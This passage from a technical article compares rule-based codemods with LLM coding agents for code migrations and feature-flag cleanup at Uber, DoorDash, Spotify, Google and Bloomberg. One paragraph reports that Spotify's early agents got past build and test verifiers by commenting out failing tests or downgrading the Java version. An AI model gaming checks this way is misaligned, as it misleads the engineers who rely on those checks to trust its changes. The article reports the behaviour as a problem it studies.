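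The mixed design could help agents overlook fewer sites, since Semgrep searches every file in the same way. It also gives the reviewer a short rule to check before the model edits anything. But the rule determines only where the edits should happen, so each edit still needs tests or human review. In SemOpt, even the location isn't certain, because the model returns the whole function and can change lines that the rule never matched. A script could reject any diff that changes lines outside the match, but it would also reject some correct edits, such as those that need a new variable.

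Semgrep now sells a version of this design called Autofix, which it released as a public beta in March 2026 (Semgrep, 2026). Semgrep's engine finds a problem, and a model suggests the fix in a pull request. The company claims that this makes fixes faster and safer. Autofix is easy to confuse with the older `--autofix` option, which applies the fix written in the rule without using a model. A team that approves a rule and its fix has approved what `--autofix` will write, but not the fixes that Autofix's model will suggest.

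## Removing feature flags at Uber and DoorDash

Uber and DoorDash both use AI agents to remove old feature flags from their code. Uber's system also relies on PolyglotPiranha rules, while DoorDash's agents edit the code directly.

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. Developers use flags to try a feature on a few users, or to shut it off quickly if it causes trouble. Once every user has the feature, or the company has dropped it, the flag is stale and its code is clutter. Stale flags can also be dangerous. In *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, DoorDash engineers Chandratre and Datar (2026) mention a trading firm that reused an old flag during a deployment and set off 45 minutes of unintended trades, which cost it $460 million.

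### How one deletion leads to the next

Suppose a delivery app has switched from a flat fee to one based on distance:

```kotlin
fun deliveryFee(order: Order): Int {
    val newFees = flags.isOn("new_fees")
    if (newFees || order.isTest) {
        return feeByDistance(order)
    } else {
        return flatFee(order)
    }
}

fun flatFee(order: Order): Int = 399

@Test
fun chargesFlatFee() {
    flags.set("new_fees", false)
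    assertEquals(399, deliveryFee(order))
}
```

The flag is now on for everyone, so its final value is `true`. Removing it takes six steps:

1. Replace the check `flags.isOn("new_fees")` with `true`.
2. The variable `newFees` is now always true, so put `true` wherever the code uses it and delete the variable.
3. The condition now reads `true || order.isTest`, which simplifies to `true`.
4. The `else` branch can never run, so delete it, along with the `if` around the other branch.
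5. Nothing calls `flatFee` any more, so delete it.
6. The test `chargesFlatFee` checks a fee that no longer exists, so delete that too. A test that turned the flag on can stay, without the line that sets the flag.

The only code left is a function that returns `feeByDistance(order)`. Most of the steps depend on an earlier one, as they did when PolyglotPiranha's linked rules removed `isLocEnabled`. For example, `flatFee` has a caller until the `else` branch is gone.

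The result depends on the flag's final value, which the code doesn't contain. If the company had abandoned the new fees, the value would be `false`, and the condition would simplify to `order.isTest`. Both branches would have to stay, because test orders would still use the distance fee. If a tool used the wrong value, the resulting code would look clean and compile, but it would charge customers the wrong amount.

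### Piranha before language models

Uber automated the removal of stale feature flags years before it had capable coding agents. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes a tool that takes a flag's name, final state and author, and produces a diff. A settings file lists the functions that read flags in the company's code. Piranha finds the calls that involve the stale flag, substitutes the final value, simplifies the conditions and deletes the dead branches. It makes a second pass for variables and wrapper functions that carry the flag's value to other code.

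Tests are harder to clean up because a tool has to decide whether to delete the whole test or only the lines about the flag. Uber's tests had the flag's value in an annotation above the test. Piranha deleted the test if that value contradicted the flag's final state, and otherwise deleted only the annotation.

Barik and colleagues considered a full analysis of which code could still run, but doubted it would be worth the effort. They built Piranha around the patterns they saw in Uber's code and left the rest to developers. For instance, it didn't handle flags with numeric or other non-boolean values, because these were less common and much harder to process.

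Every week, Uber's pipeline took a list of apparently stale flags from the company's flag management system and ran Piranha on each. Each diff took less than three minutes to generate and went to the flag's author, who could accept it, edit it, or reject it and mark the flag as still in use. Developers didn't always respond, so Uber added a bot to remind them.

The Piranha paper, presented in 2020 at the software engineering conference ICSE, reports results for 1,381 flags. More than 85% of Piranha's diffs compiled and passed their tests, and developers merged 65% without changes.

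The original Piranha consisted of separate tools for Java, Swift and Objective-C. PolyglotPiranha replaced them with a single engine, and Ketkar and colleagues reported that its industrial use produced 1,611 pull requests.

In both versions, the tool's maintainers are responsible for its rules. The developer who owns a flag sees only the diff, and may be the only person who knows whether the feature is finished. So although Piranha is a codemod whose rules made the diffs easy to produce and fairly predictable, flag owners at Uber still reviewed the diffs rather than the rules.

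### AutoClean

Uber's current system, AutoClean, has removed more than 16,000 stale flags and over 1 million lines of code, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). That averages roughly 60 lines per flag, so the typical diff is probably short enough to read in full.

InfoQ's summary lists AI agents, PolyglotPiranha transformations, repairs to failures in continuous integration (the automatic builds and tests that run on each proposed change), and independent validation by a system called CodeCourt. The team that owns the code then reviews the change. Uber's *Programming Systems* page says the Piranha tools remove flags from both production and test code.

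The fixed part of AutoClean is therefore PolyglotPiranha's structural editing. Neither account specifies what CodeCourt checks, or whether the agents write new rules or only pass a flag's name and value to existing ones. The repair stage presumably uses agents too, since a fixed rule couldn't anticipate every way a build might fail.

If the agents only supply a name and a value, the same few rules have run thousands of times, and Uber's engineers have had many chances to find mistakes in them. If the agents write a new rule for each flag, somebody would have to check an untested rule for a change of only about 60 lines, when reading the diff would nearly always be quicker.

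The repairs weaken the guarantee that a deterministic engine provides. Suppose a rule deletes `flatFee` and the build fails because a reporting script still uses it. An agent could fix the build by restoring the function, changing the script to use `feeByDistance`, or deleting the script's calculation. All three might pass the tests, but they would affect the company's reports differently. An owner reading the final diff would want to know which lines came from the rules and which from a repair, and separate commits would be an easy way to show this.

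### DoorDash's agents

DoorDash has more than 60,000 flags, and its developers create about 2,300 more each month. In May 2026, 1,659 were stale, meaning they were still in the code, nobody had changed their settings for 90 days, and they were neither retired nor on a list of exceptions. The company estimates that removing a flag by hand takes an engineer one to two hours.

Its system works in two phases. In the first, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 collects the tickets for stale flags and looks up each flag's current state on the platform that controls them. It then searches the code and writes a report with a proposed final value and a list of affected files. An engineer has to confirm the value before any code changes. This catches cases such as a rollout that the company abandoned after reaching 60% of users, where somebody has to decide whether to finish or reverse it.

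In the second phase, a separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 removes each flag. Each agent works in its own copy of the code, because agents in early versions overwrote one another's changes. The agent edits the code and tests, then runs the build, the tests and a linter, which checks style and common errors. It must also make sure that tests run at least 95% of the changed lines. If a check fails, the agent tries to fix the problem. The system stops the agent after an hour. The finished pull request goes to the flag's owner.

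The engineer's early approval settles what the flag's value should be and shows which files are likely to change, but unlike approving a codemod, it doesn't determine the edits. Chandratre and Datar ran each removal only once, so their results don't show how much the edits vary between runs.

### What counted as usable

Chandratre and Datar evaluated the 50 most recent flag removals as of April 14, 2026, all in Kotlin code. Forty-one of the flags were simple on/off switches, and the other nine held text or numbers. The researchers judged each pull request by whether it passed CI, whether the code was correct and what the reviewing developer decided.

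| Complexity | Flags | Accepted unchanged | Accepted after revision | Failed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 min | $2.69 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10.4 min | $3.46 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 17.7 min | $6.20 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 13.8 min | $4.79 |

Of the 50 pull requests, 45 (90%) were usable, including 14 that developers accepted only after minor fixes, usually one more attempt by the agent. The company's blog post, *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (2026), describes all 45 as merge-ready, but only 31 (62%) were ready when the agent first submitted them. For complex flags, 11 of 26 were ready at that point. The researchers assigned the complexity labels afterwards, so hindsight may have made the link between complexity and readiness look slightly stronger.

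All five failures had the same cause. In each, several functions passed the flag's value along, as in this simplified example:

```kotlin
fun checkout(order: Order) = total(order, flags.isOn("new_fees"))

fun total(order: Order, newFees: Boolean) =
    order.price + fee(order, newFees)

fun fee(order: Order, newFees: Boolean) =
    if (newFees) feeByDistance(order) else flatFee(order)
```

A complete removal deletes the `newFees` parameter from `total` and `fee`, and the matching argument from every call to them. In DoorDash's code, a flag's value could pass through more than five layers of function calls, and the agents missed one or two layers, so an engineer had to finish the removal.

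Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs or regressions from any of the 50 changes, and they conclude that the system is limited by incomplete cleanup rather than incorrect changes. If so, its failures are the safer kind, because a leftover parameter that is always true is untidy but harmless, while deleting code that is still in use could break the app. However, seeing no bugs in 50 removals is compatible with a true bug rate of up to about 6%, and they don't report how long they watched for problems after merging.

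The paper also explains the 14 revisions in two different ways. In one place, it attributes six to insufficient test coverage and eight to incomplete removal of dead code. The breakdown by complexity again attributes six to coverage, but it attributes six others to incorrect changes to tests and only two to leftover variables. The difference matters because an incorrectly changed test is a correctness error, even if the app works, and the agent's permission to open a pull request depends partly on tests it has just edited.

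Removing a flag requires deleting some tests, so a rule against touching tests wouldn't work. A reviewer has to check that each deleted test concerned the old behavior, because a coverage threshold can't show this. In the delivery example, `chargesFlatFee` should go, but a test that free orders have no delivery fee should stay, even if it sets the flag to `false`.

The coverage threshold showed why checks should run outside the agent. DoorDash instructed its agents to reach 95% coverage, but they sometimes miscalculated it. Its CI system measured coverage separately and rejected six pull requests on their first attempt, all because of these miscalculations.

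### Time and cost

The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model fees, though a few took around 40 minutes or cost as much as $19. At the average price, clearing all 1,659 stale flags would cost about $8,000. Engineers would need between 1,659 and 3,318 hours to remove them by hand, if the company's estimate is right.

These figures overstate the saving somewhat, because the 13.8 minutes include only the agent's time. An engineer still has to confirm the value and review the pull request, and Chandratre and Datar didn't measure how long that takes. If it took 15 minutes per flag, the backlog would need about 415 more hours of engineers' time. That would cost far more than the model, but still much less than doing the work manually.

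They hope to reduce this by letting the system approve easy cases itself, such as an on/off flag that is on for all users and also defaults to on in the code. For these flags, the owner's review of the diff would be the only human check left.

### Whether rules could have worked at DoorDash

Chandratre and Datar considered Piranha and PolyglotPiranha and judged them unsuitable. Their main reason is that DoorDash spreads each flag over three files. One defines the flag's name, another has a wrapper function that looks up the value, and a third calls the wrapper and decides what to do. Shortened, their example looks like this:

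```kotlin
// RuntimeKeys.kt
const val ENABLE_X = "enable_feature_x"

// FeatureFlags.kt
fun shouldEnableX(userId: String): Boolean =
    dvClient.getBoolean(ENABLE_X, withContext("user_id" to userId), false)

// MyService.kt
if (featureFlags.shouldEnableX(userId)) handleNewPath()
else handleOldPath()
```

They argue that tools which match patterns in a syntax tree can't follow the connections between these files. But this particular example seems to be within reach of linked rules. In simplified notation, two rules could do most of the work:

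```
find_wrapper  (seed)
  match:    fun :[wrapper](:[params]): Boolean =
              dvClient.getBoolean(ENABLE_X, :[rest])
  replace:  (nothing)
  next:     replace_call, whole codebase

replace_call
  match:    :[[object]].:[wrapper](:[args])
  replace:  true
  next:     simplify the condition, same function
```

The first rule stores the name `shouldEnableX`, and the second replaces calls to it anywhere in the codebase. Even the original Piranha tracked simple wrappers. The two rules would wrongly replace calls if another class had a function with the same name, and each different style of wrapper would need its own pattern. A long chain of parameters would be even harder to handle, since the rules would have to change every function and every call together. DoorDash's agents failed on such chains, and a type-aware tool that can remove a parameter everywhere at once might help either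 system.

Their second reason is that the flag's correct value isn't in the code. In the example, the default is `false`, and a tool that relied on it would delete the new feature and keep the old one. Agents face the same danger, as Chandratre and Datar acknowledge. In 2020, Uber's pipeline was already getting the value from its flag management system and passing it to Piranha.

They also point to flags that hold text, numbers or structured data, and to the changes that tests need. A rule can easily replace a lookup with a fixed string, but working out what the rest of the program no longer needs may not be easy. The argument about tests seems the strongest, because unless tests declare their flags in a standard way, as Uber's did, a person or a program has to understand what each test is for.

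The case against using rules at DoorDash is therefore plausible for some flags but weak for others. Chandratre and Datar don't report trying Piranha on their code, so it is unclear how many of the 50 it could have handled. They say that Piranha may suit companies whose code reads flags directly.

### What the owners see

In all three systems, the person who makes the final decision reads a diff. The systems differ in what has happened before that.

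| | Original Piranha | AutoClean | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the edits | fixed rules | PolyglotPiranha rules, then repairs | an agent |
| Human check before the edits | none for the individual flag | not specified | an engineer confirms the final value |
| Final reviewer | the flag's author | the team that owns the code | the flag's owner |

After a few diffs from the original Piranha, owners could learn that it deletes branches and annotations but doesn't reorganize code, so they could concentrate on whether the flag was really stale. An agent can change anything, so the owner has to check every line. But it can also do things that fixed rules can't easily do, such as rewriting a test or renaming a variable whose name no longer makes sense. DoorDash's agents didn't always make these changes. One reviewer found a removal correct but complained that the variable names were now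 misleading.

Uber's 16,000 flags and DoorDash's 90% aren't directly comparable, because the first is a running total and the second is a success rate. InfoQ's summary doesn't give the number of flags AutoClean tried to remove or the share of its changes that owners rejected or corrected. AutoClean also combines rules with agents, so its total can't be credited to either method alone.

The closest match is between the share of the original Piranha's diffs that developers merged unchanged (65%) and the share of DoorDash's pull requests that they accepted unchanged (62%). DoorDash's sample had only 50 flags, so sampling error alone could put its true rate anywhere from about 48% to 74%. The flags also differed. Piranha skipped flags with non-boolean values, while DoorDash's sample included some, and more than half of its flags were complex. But a DoorDash engineer had already confirmed each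 flag's final value, whereas some of Piranha's diffs may have gone unmerged because the flag was still in use.

Chandratre and Datar list several other companies that have used language models to remove flags, including Google, Duolingo and Atlassian, but found no published success rates or costs among them. DoorDash could make a proper comparison by running PolyglotPiranha on the same 50 flags with the same confirmed values, then checking the results against the accepted removals it already has for at least 45 of them.

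## Spotify and Google: models that edit the code directly

Spotify's experience is stronger evidence than DoorDash's, because Spotify had used deterministic scripts to change code across the company for years before it gave some of that work to a model. DoorDash decided against rules without reporting a trial of them on its own code. Google also had long experience with deterministic tools, and its engineers still chose to have models edit the code directly in several large migrations. Both companies found that programmers write the same thing in more ways than the author of a codemod can foresee.

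### Spotify's scripts

Upgrading a library at Spotify used to mean asking hundreds of teams to change their own code, which took months. With the company's Fleet Management system, the library's owners instead write a script that edits source code, and the system runs it on every affected repository and opens the pull requests. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by Spotify engineers Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic, reports that for 70% of the company's software, scripts cut migration times from nearly a year to under a week.

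The other 30% had too many edge cases. Migrations there often stayed unfinished, which left old and new code side by side and made the next migration harder.

Even replacing one method can take many different edits. Suppose a Java library has a method `fetch(id)`, which returns null if it finds nothing. The new version replaces it with `find(id)`, which returns an `Optional`, a container that may be empty. Here are four places that use the old method, with the edit each one needs:

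```java
Item a = client.fetch(id);                   // add .orElse(null)
ids.stream().map(client::fetch);             // write out the call in full
when(client.fetch("x")).thenReturn(item);    // wrap the test's fake result
class CachedClient extends Client {
    @Override Item fetch(String id) { ... }  // change the type and every return
}
```

A script needs separate code for each of these, and across thousands of components it will meet many more.

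Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes a script that updates the versions of Java libraries listed in Maven build files. The basic task is simple, but handling the corner cases made the script grow to over 20,000 lines, about 160 times the length of the Coccinelle script that converted the Linux kernel's memory requests. Nobody can approve a program that long by reading it before a run, so people have to rely on its tests and track record.

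This is a serious problem for the argument that a codemod is a short text to review, but it doesn't apply to most of Spotify's automated changes. Spotify still counts library updates among the jobs that scripts do well, and it doesn't claim to have replaced the Maven script. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that Fleet Management has merged more than 2.5 million pull requests, the vast majority with no human involved. Scripts must have made nearly all of them, since the company's agent had only about 1,500 merged pull requests by November 2025.

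Spotify also complained that few teams had the expertise to write complicated scripts. A model could help by writing the scripts, but Spotify's posts don't describe trying this. They compare scripts written by people with edits made by a model.

### Honk

In February 2025, Spotify began testing agents in place of the scripts. An engineer writes a prompt describing the change, and an agent called Honk edits each repository. Fleet Management still chooses the repositories and opens the pull requests.

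In the first version, the engineer listed the files and the model edited them in a simple loop of up to 10 turns. It handled one-line changes well, but when it had to change a method and every call to that method, it often ran out of turns or forgot the task. Spotify then switched to Claude Code. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) reports that the company had used it for about 50 migrations by November 2025. One of them replaced classes that relied on AutoValue, a library for simple data objects, with Java's built-in records.

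Honk can't open a pull request until the code passes a set of verifiers, programs that format, build and test it. Early agents sometimes got around these checks by commenting out failing tests or switching to an older version of Java. Spotify therefore added a second model, the judge, which compared each diff with the prompt. The next post in the series, also called *Background Coding Agents* (2025), reports that the judge rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected its work in half of those cases.

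Spotify had not measured how often the judge was right. By March 2026 it had removed the judge, which was blocking valid changes, and found that instructions in the prompt were enough for newer models. Honk now also runs each change through Spotify's normal CI builds before opening a pull request.

None of this reliably catches the error that Spotify considers most serious, a change that passes CI but does the wrong thing. Such errors are hard to spot when a migration covers thousands of components, especially because an agent, unlike a script, can make different mistakes in different components.

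In late 2025, Honk took about three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests, and by March 2026 it took 10 days. Not all of these were migrations, since by then developers could also use Slack to ask Honk for everyday changes. Later in 2026, Spotify used the system to move its backend services to a new version of Java in three days.

Spotify estimates that Honk, its coding agent, cuts the time migrations take by 60% to 90% compared with writing the code by hand. The estimate doesn't show whether Honk is faster than a migration script.

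Review is now the bottleneck, because developers at Spotify open pull requests 76% more often than before. Kelly-Fenton and Mitic described several remedies, such as letting the engineer who runs a migration approve its pull requests and perhaps merging documentation changes automatically. The first saves time but removes an independent check, and the engineer who wrote the prompt may not know each team's code.

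### How Google divides the work

Google's best-documented migration changed identification numbers from 32 bits to 64. A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and some of the company's systems were in danger of running out of IDs. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, explain the problem with a toy shop. Its program contains a line like this:

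```java
return firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31);
```

The highest bit of a 32-bit number is at position 31, counting from zero, but in a 64-bit number it is at position 63, so the 31 has to change too. The compiler won't report a 31 left unchanged, because the code still compiles. A rule could easily replace it, but only if the rule's author knew that the program contained such a line.

The system runs every night and works as follows:

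1. A developer names the ID to migrate. Kythe, Google's tool for indexing code, finds every reference to it, then the references to those, up to five steps away.
2. Simple checks, many of them regular expressions, sort these places into ones that need changing, ones that don't, and ones that need a closer look.
3. The model receives each file with the likely lines marked and a short prompt. It makes three attempts and can edit any line in the file.
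4. The system rejects an attempt if it changes only the spacing, doesn't parse, or breaks the build or the tests. It also asks the model whether the change was necessary.
5. If more than one attempt passes, the system picks one at random.
6. A developer inspects the result, corrects it if necessary, and sends it to the code's owners for approval.

The search in the first two steps is deterministic, which addresses direct editing's common tendency to miss sites. It still misses references more than five steps away, but it only needs to point the model near the right place. In one test, the marked lines used a variable that held the ID, and the model correctly changed the line that set the variable. In another, it changed an ID and the matching number inside a SQL string. Rules often can't do that, as SPELL's trouble with web templates showed.

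Ziftci and colleagues argue that writing rules for all these cases would be impractical. They didn't test this claim, so it remains the judgment of experienced engineers. Three developers used the system to migrate 39 IDs over 12 months, submitting 595 code changes.

| Who wrote the change | Code changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 36% |
| The model, then a developer | 229 | 38% |
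| A developer alone | 152 | 26% |

The paper's headline figure, that the model generated 74.45% of the code changes, combines the first two rows. Developers edited more than half of those changes before submitting them.

The model also made 69.46% of the 93,574 "edits", which are single characters added, deleted or replaced. This percentage slightly overstates the model's contribution, because its bad edits still counted when a developer undid them, although the developer's corrections counted too. Two of the 39 IDs account for half of all the edits.

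The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration took. They didn't track their hours, and they had helped improve the system, so they weren't neutral. They were also comparing it with earlier migrations in which people found the code to change with regular expressions and edited it by hand. As at Spotify, the saving matters, but it wasn't measured against a codemod.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) covers the same work and three other migrations. It reports that in most of the ID changes, a person had to undo at least some wrong or unnecessary edits. The model did better on test files that used JUnit 3, an old version of a Java testing library. The team had judged that syntax-tree tools couldn't handle all the edge cases in moving these files to JUnit 4. Google moved 5,359 files in three months and committed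 about 87% of the model's code unchanged.

But the model produced changes faster than people could review them, so the team limited how many it generated each week, and a faster model wouldn't have finished that migration any sooner.

### Reading a prompt and reading a rule

Supporters of direct editing can reply that a prompt is also a short text, and an easier one to read than a codemod. It is in English, and a team can discuss it, keep it under version control and test it on sample files. Google's prompt for replacing Joda-Time, an old Java library for dates and times, shows how similar the two can look. One line tells the model to call `java.time.Duration.ofMillis()` instead of Joda's `Duration.millis()`. As a Comby rule, that would be:

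```
match:    Duration.millis(:[n])
rewrite:  Duration.ofMillis(:[n])
```

A reviewer can read a codemod's rule and know what the engine will write at every match. A prompt is a less reliable guide, because the model will probably make the requested edit but may also do something else. In the ID migration, Google's model sometimes reformatted code or added pointless comments. Its output also varied between runs on identical input, even with the temperature set to zero. When the system chooses at random among the attempts that pass, a reviewer can't predict from the prompt which version it will send for review.

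The same freedom lets a prompt cover cases that a rule can't. Joda's `Interval`, a period with a start and an end, has no direct equivalent in Java's standard library. Google's prompt suggests a replacement from another library and includes the instruction to "be very careful", which can't be written in a Comby rule. That instruction may well improve the model's edits, but a reviewer can't use it to predict them. Similarly, Google's prompt for the ID migration asks for a larger type, updated references and tests with large IDs, but it doesn't mention the number 31. The model has to work out that 31 should become 63, and the reviewer has to look at the edited file to find out whether it did.

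Reading a prompt can still catch mistakes. The Joda prompt equates `new Instant(Long.MAX_VALUE)`, which a programmer might use to mean "never", with `Instant.MAX` in the standard library. It also replaces `getMillis()` with `toEpochMilli()`. Both instructions look reasonable, but they don't work together:

```java
new Instant(Long.MAX_VALUE).getMillis()   // Joda: 9223372036854775807
Instant.MAX.toEpochMilli()                // java.time: ArithmeticException
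```

`Instant.MAX` is too far in the future for its value in milliseconds to fit in a 64-bit number, so the new code fails when it runs. A reviewer who knew both libraries could have found this problem by reading the prompt.

However, fixing it would be harder than correcting and rerunning a rule. If the team corrected the prompt and reran the model, the new edits might differ in places they had already approved. They could instead keep the old edits and repair the faulty ones, but they couldn't locate those from the prompt, because the model may have followed the bad instruction at some sites and not at others.

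Corner cases are a problem for prompts too. Kelly-Fenton and Mitic said that varied code leads to complicated prompts full of conditions, much like the scripts they replaced. Spotify warns that a prompt written to cover every case can fail when the agent meets something unexpected. It also advises engineers to state when the agent should do nothing, which is the purpose of exclusions in a Semgrep rule.

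The fourth post in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series describes a migration away from two heavily used datasets that were being retired. About 1,800 data pipelines, built with three different frameworks, read from them directly. Code for two of the frameworks was fairly uniform, but teams wrote code for the third, Scio, in such different ways that the prompt became unwieldy, and the engineers gave up on automating the Scio migrations.

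For the other two, the engineers first gave Honk a guide adapted from one written for people. Honk had to infer which new field matched each old one, and was often wrong. Results improved once the engineers added tables pairing every old field with its new one. Such a table is close to a rule, and a reviewer can check it line by line. A script might have used the same table, but it would also have needed to recognize the fields in each team's code.

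The team merged 240 pull requests and estimates that it saved 10 engineering weeks. That seems too high, since 10 weeks was also the estimate for migrating everything by hand, including the Scio pipelines that Honk didn't migrate. The owners also had to spend time testing the changes manually, because few of the repositories had build-time tests that Honk could use to check its work.

### Checking the edits instead

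If the prompt doesn't determine the edits, the team has to check the edits, and reading them all is slow. At Airbnb, a model rewrote 3,400 test files for a new library, a job that engineers had expected to take a year and a half. According to *AI accelerated migrations at scale* (Covey Brandt, 2025), the work took four developer weeks, plus two more for code review. At 40 hours a week, that allows about 85 seconds of review per file, which may be enough to notice something odd, but not to compare every test with the original.

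For each migration, Airbnb's engineers relied on a validation program that ran outside the model's control. The model edited only files that failed validation, and retried each one until it passed or the model reached a limit. Such a program can be short and deterministic even when the edits are long and nondeterministic. For the Java example above, it might check that no file still calls `fetch` and that no test has disappeared. Reviewers could read this program instead of a codemod, but they would learn only that the edits have certain properties, not what the edits are.

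Google has taken this further in moving machine learning models from TensorFlow, an older framework, to JAX. The frameworks work so differently that call-by-call translation is often impossible. For example, a TensorFlow layer can update its own stored averages, whereas in JAX the surrounding code has to pass them in and collect the new ones. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a deterministic search for everything the old model depends on. An AI planner turns the results into a list of steps, and a coding agent carries them out, building and testing as it goes. The system made migrations of complex YouTube models 6.4 to 8 times faster than manual work.

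People can read the plan before the agent writes any code. Each step lists the files involved, instructions and a condition for completion. A reader could notice that the plan leaves out a layer, but couldn't tell whether the agent will translate the other layers correctly. Batch normalization, a common operation, adds a small constant that is 0.001 by default in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in Flax, the JAX library that Google uses. An agent that left the constant at Flax's default would produce code that looks right but gives slightly different results.

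To catch such errors, the system searches for the input on which the old and new versions of a layer disagree most (Rogers and Ranganathan, *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, 2026). This is a much stronger check than a few ordinary tests, although failing to find a large difference doesn't prove that none exists. It suits numerical code especially well, because most programs' outputs are harder for a computer to compare. Experts at Google still review the finished code.

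Singer reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that in 2026 an automated library upgrade at Spotify passed all its checks, then failed in production and affected users. Singer doesn't say whether a script or an agent made the change. Spotify has since been strengthening its checks and its ability to undo changes, and it now schedules automated changes for when the teams that own the code are at work.

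## Bloomberg: a model that fills in a form and a model that writes the files

At Spotify and Google, the model edits the code itself. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two migrations that use the model differently. In the first, of C++ projects, the model only fills in a form, and templates written by people turn its answers into the new files. In the second, of Python projects, the model writes the files.

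Bloomberg, the financial data company, used to publish instructions for such migrations and ask every team to follow them, so each team ran into the same problems separately. Now a central team builds a pipeline that opens the pull requests.

### From an old build file to a new one

A build file lists a program's source files, the libraries it needs and the compiler flags (settings). Bloomberg is moving its C++ projects from its own build system to CMake, which is widely used elsewhere.

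Suppose a repository contains a C++ program that calculates bond yields and a Python script that draws charts of them. The program's old build file might look like this:

```make
PROGRAM = yields
SOURCES = main.cpp curve.cpp
LIBS    = -lrates -lpthread
FLAGS   = -O2 -DUSE_CACHE
```

The model reads the file and copies the relevant values into a JSON object:

```json
{
  "program": "yields",
  "sources": ["main.cpp", "curve.cpp"],
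  "libraries": ["rates", "pthread"],
  "flags": ["-O2", "-DUSE_CACHE"]
}
```

A program checks this object against a schema, which specifies the fields the object must have and the type of value in each. A fixed template then inserts the values:

```
add_executable({{program}} {{sources}})
target_compile_options({{program}} PRIVATE {{flags}})
target_link_libraries({{program}} PRIVATE {{libraries}})
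```

The first line of the new file therefore reads `add_executable(yields main.cpp curve.cpp)`. The pipeline then builds the project and runs its unit tests before opening a pull request.

A simple parser could read a build file as regular as this one. Real build files often set a value in one place and change it in another, which makes them harder to parse. But for one group of C++ projects, the old format was regular enough that Bloomberg could leave the model out. The template needs only the JSON, so it doesn't have to change when something other than the model produces it.

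Here people write the program and the model supplies its input for each repository, which is the reverse of a model-written codemod. Sampling can therefore cause a new mistake in every repository, as in direct editing, but only in the values on the form. Reading the template shows what every CMake file will look like, but not whether a particular file lists the right sources.

### Mistakes in the template and mistakes in the form

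Suppose the old build system compiled everything as C++20 by default, and the engineer who wrote the template forgot this. Any project that uses newer C++ features may now fail to build. One more line in the template fixes them all:

```
target_compile_features({{program}} PRIVATE cxx_std_20)
```

If the team has kept the JSON, it can regenerate all the files without calling the model, and nothing else in them will change. Repositories that have already merged the faulty file will need a second pull request.

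If the model instead leaves `curve.cpp` out of the yield program's form, only that repository is affected. Someone can correct that list, or the pipeline can run the model again.

However, if hundreds of build files share a construct that the model misreads, the same extraction mistake will appear in all of them. Correcting the prompt and rerunning the model could then introduce new errors, as in direct editing. Comparing the old and new JSON would reveal these errors, and is much easier than comparing two sets of freely written files.

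### What a schema can check

Model providers can now guarantee that a form has the right structure. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a setting that restricts what the model can generate, so the result is always valid JSON with the required fields and types. But a form that leaves out `curve.cpp` is also valid, because a list with only one file still has the required type. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide to a similar feature, warns that the results "can still contain mistakes".

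Such mistakes are common in harder extraction tasks. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on answering questions about documents by filling in JSON. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were exactly right. The scoring was strict, and would mark "United States" wrong if the expected answer was "American". Copying file names from a build file should be easier, so Bloomberg's error rate was probably lower. The gap between fitting the schema and being correct can be much wider for a small model. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested ordering agents, every order from Gemma-2-2B fitted the schema, but only 2% were correct.

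Besides validating against the schema, an ordinary program could confirm that every file in `sources` exists and flag any `.cpp` file in the folder that isn't listed. A person would have to review the flagged files, since some may be unused, but this check would find the unlisted `curve.cpp` before the build.

Bloomberg didn't run a controlled comparison of forms and freely written files. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) reports one for a different task, translating questions about Java code into queries for the analysis tool Joern. The model either wrote the query itself or filled in a JSON form that a fixed program turned into a query. Both set-ups allowed three attempts, with error messages after failures.

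| Model | Correct when the model wrote the query (%) | Correct when it filled in a form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 |

The small models gained little because they often failed to complete the form properly. For Qwen 72B, nearly all the improvement came from questions about how data flows through a program. The form had fields for the start and end of the flow, so the model didn't have to express them in Joern's language.

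The experiment had only 20 questions, and Narasimhan's query-writing program covered all of them. A real user could ask something the form has no field for. Joern's query language is also obscure, whereas models were trained on plenty of CMake. Newer models would probably write both better. A form might therefore improve accuracy less at Bloomberg than in the experiment, though it would still make the files uniform.

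### The Python packaging migration

The chart script has no build file to convert. It runs in a shared environment where Bloomberg has already installed many packages, so it has never needed a list of the ones it uses. The migration turns it into a package of its own, which does need one. Here is part of the script:

```python
import importlib
import yaml
from PIL import Image

def export(chart, settings):
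    plugin = importlib.import_module(settings["exporter"])
    plugin.save(chart)
```

The model might write this packaging file for it:

```toml
[project]
name = "yield-charts"
version = "1.0.0"
requires-python = ">=3.11"
dependencies = ["PyYAML", "pillow"]
```

The script imports `yaml` and `PIL`, but the packaging file lists PyYAML and pillow, the packages that provide them. The script also loads an export plug-in named in a settings file. A search of the script's imports would miss the plug-in, and this list of dependencies omits it too.

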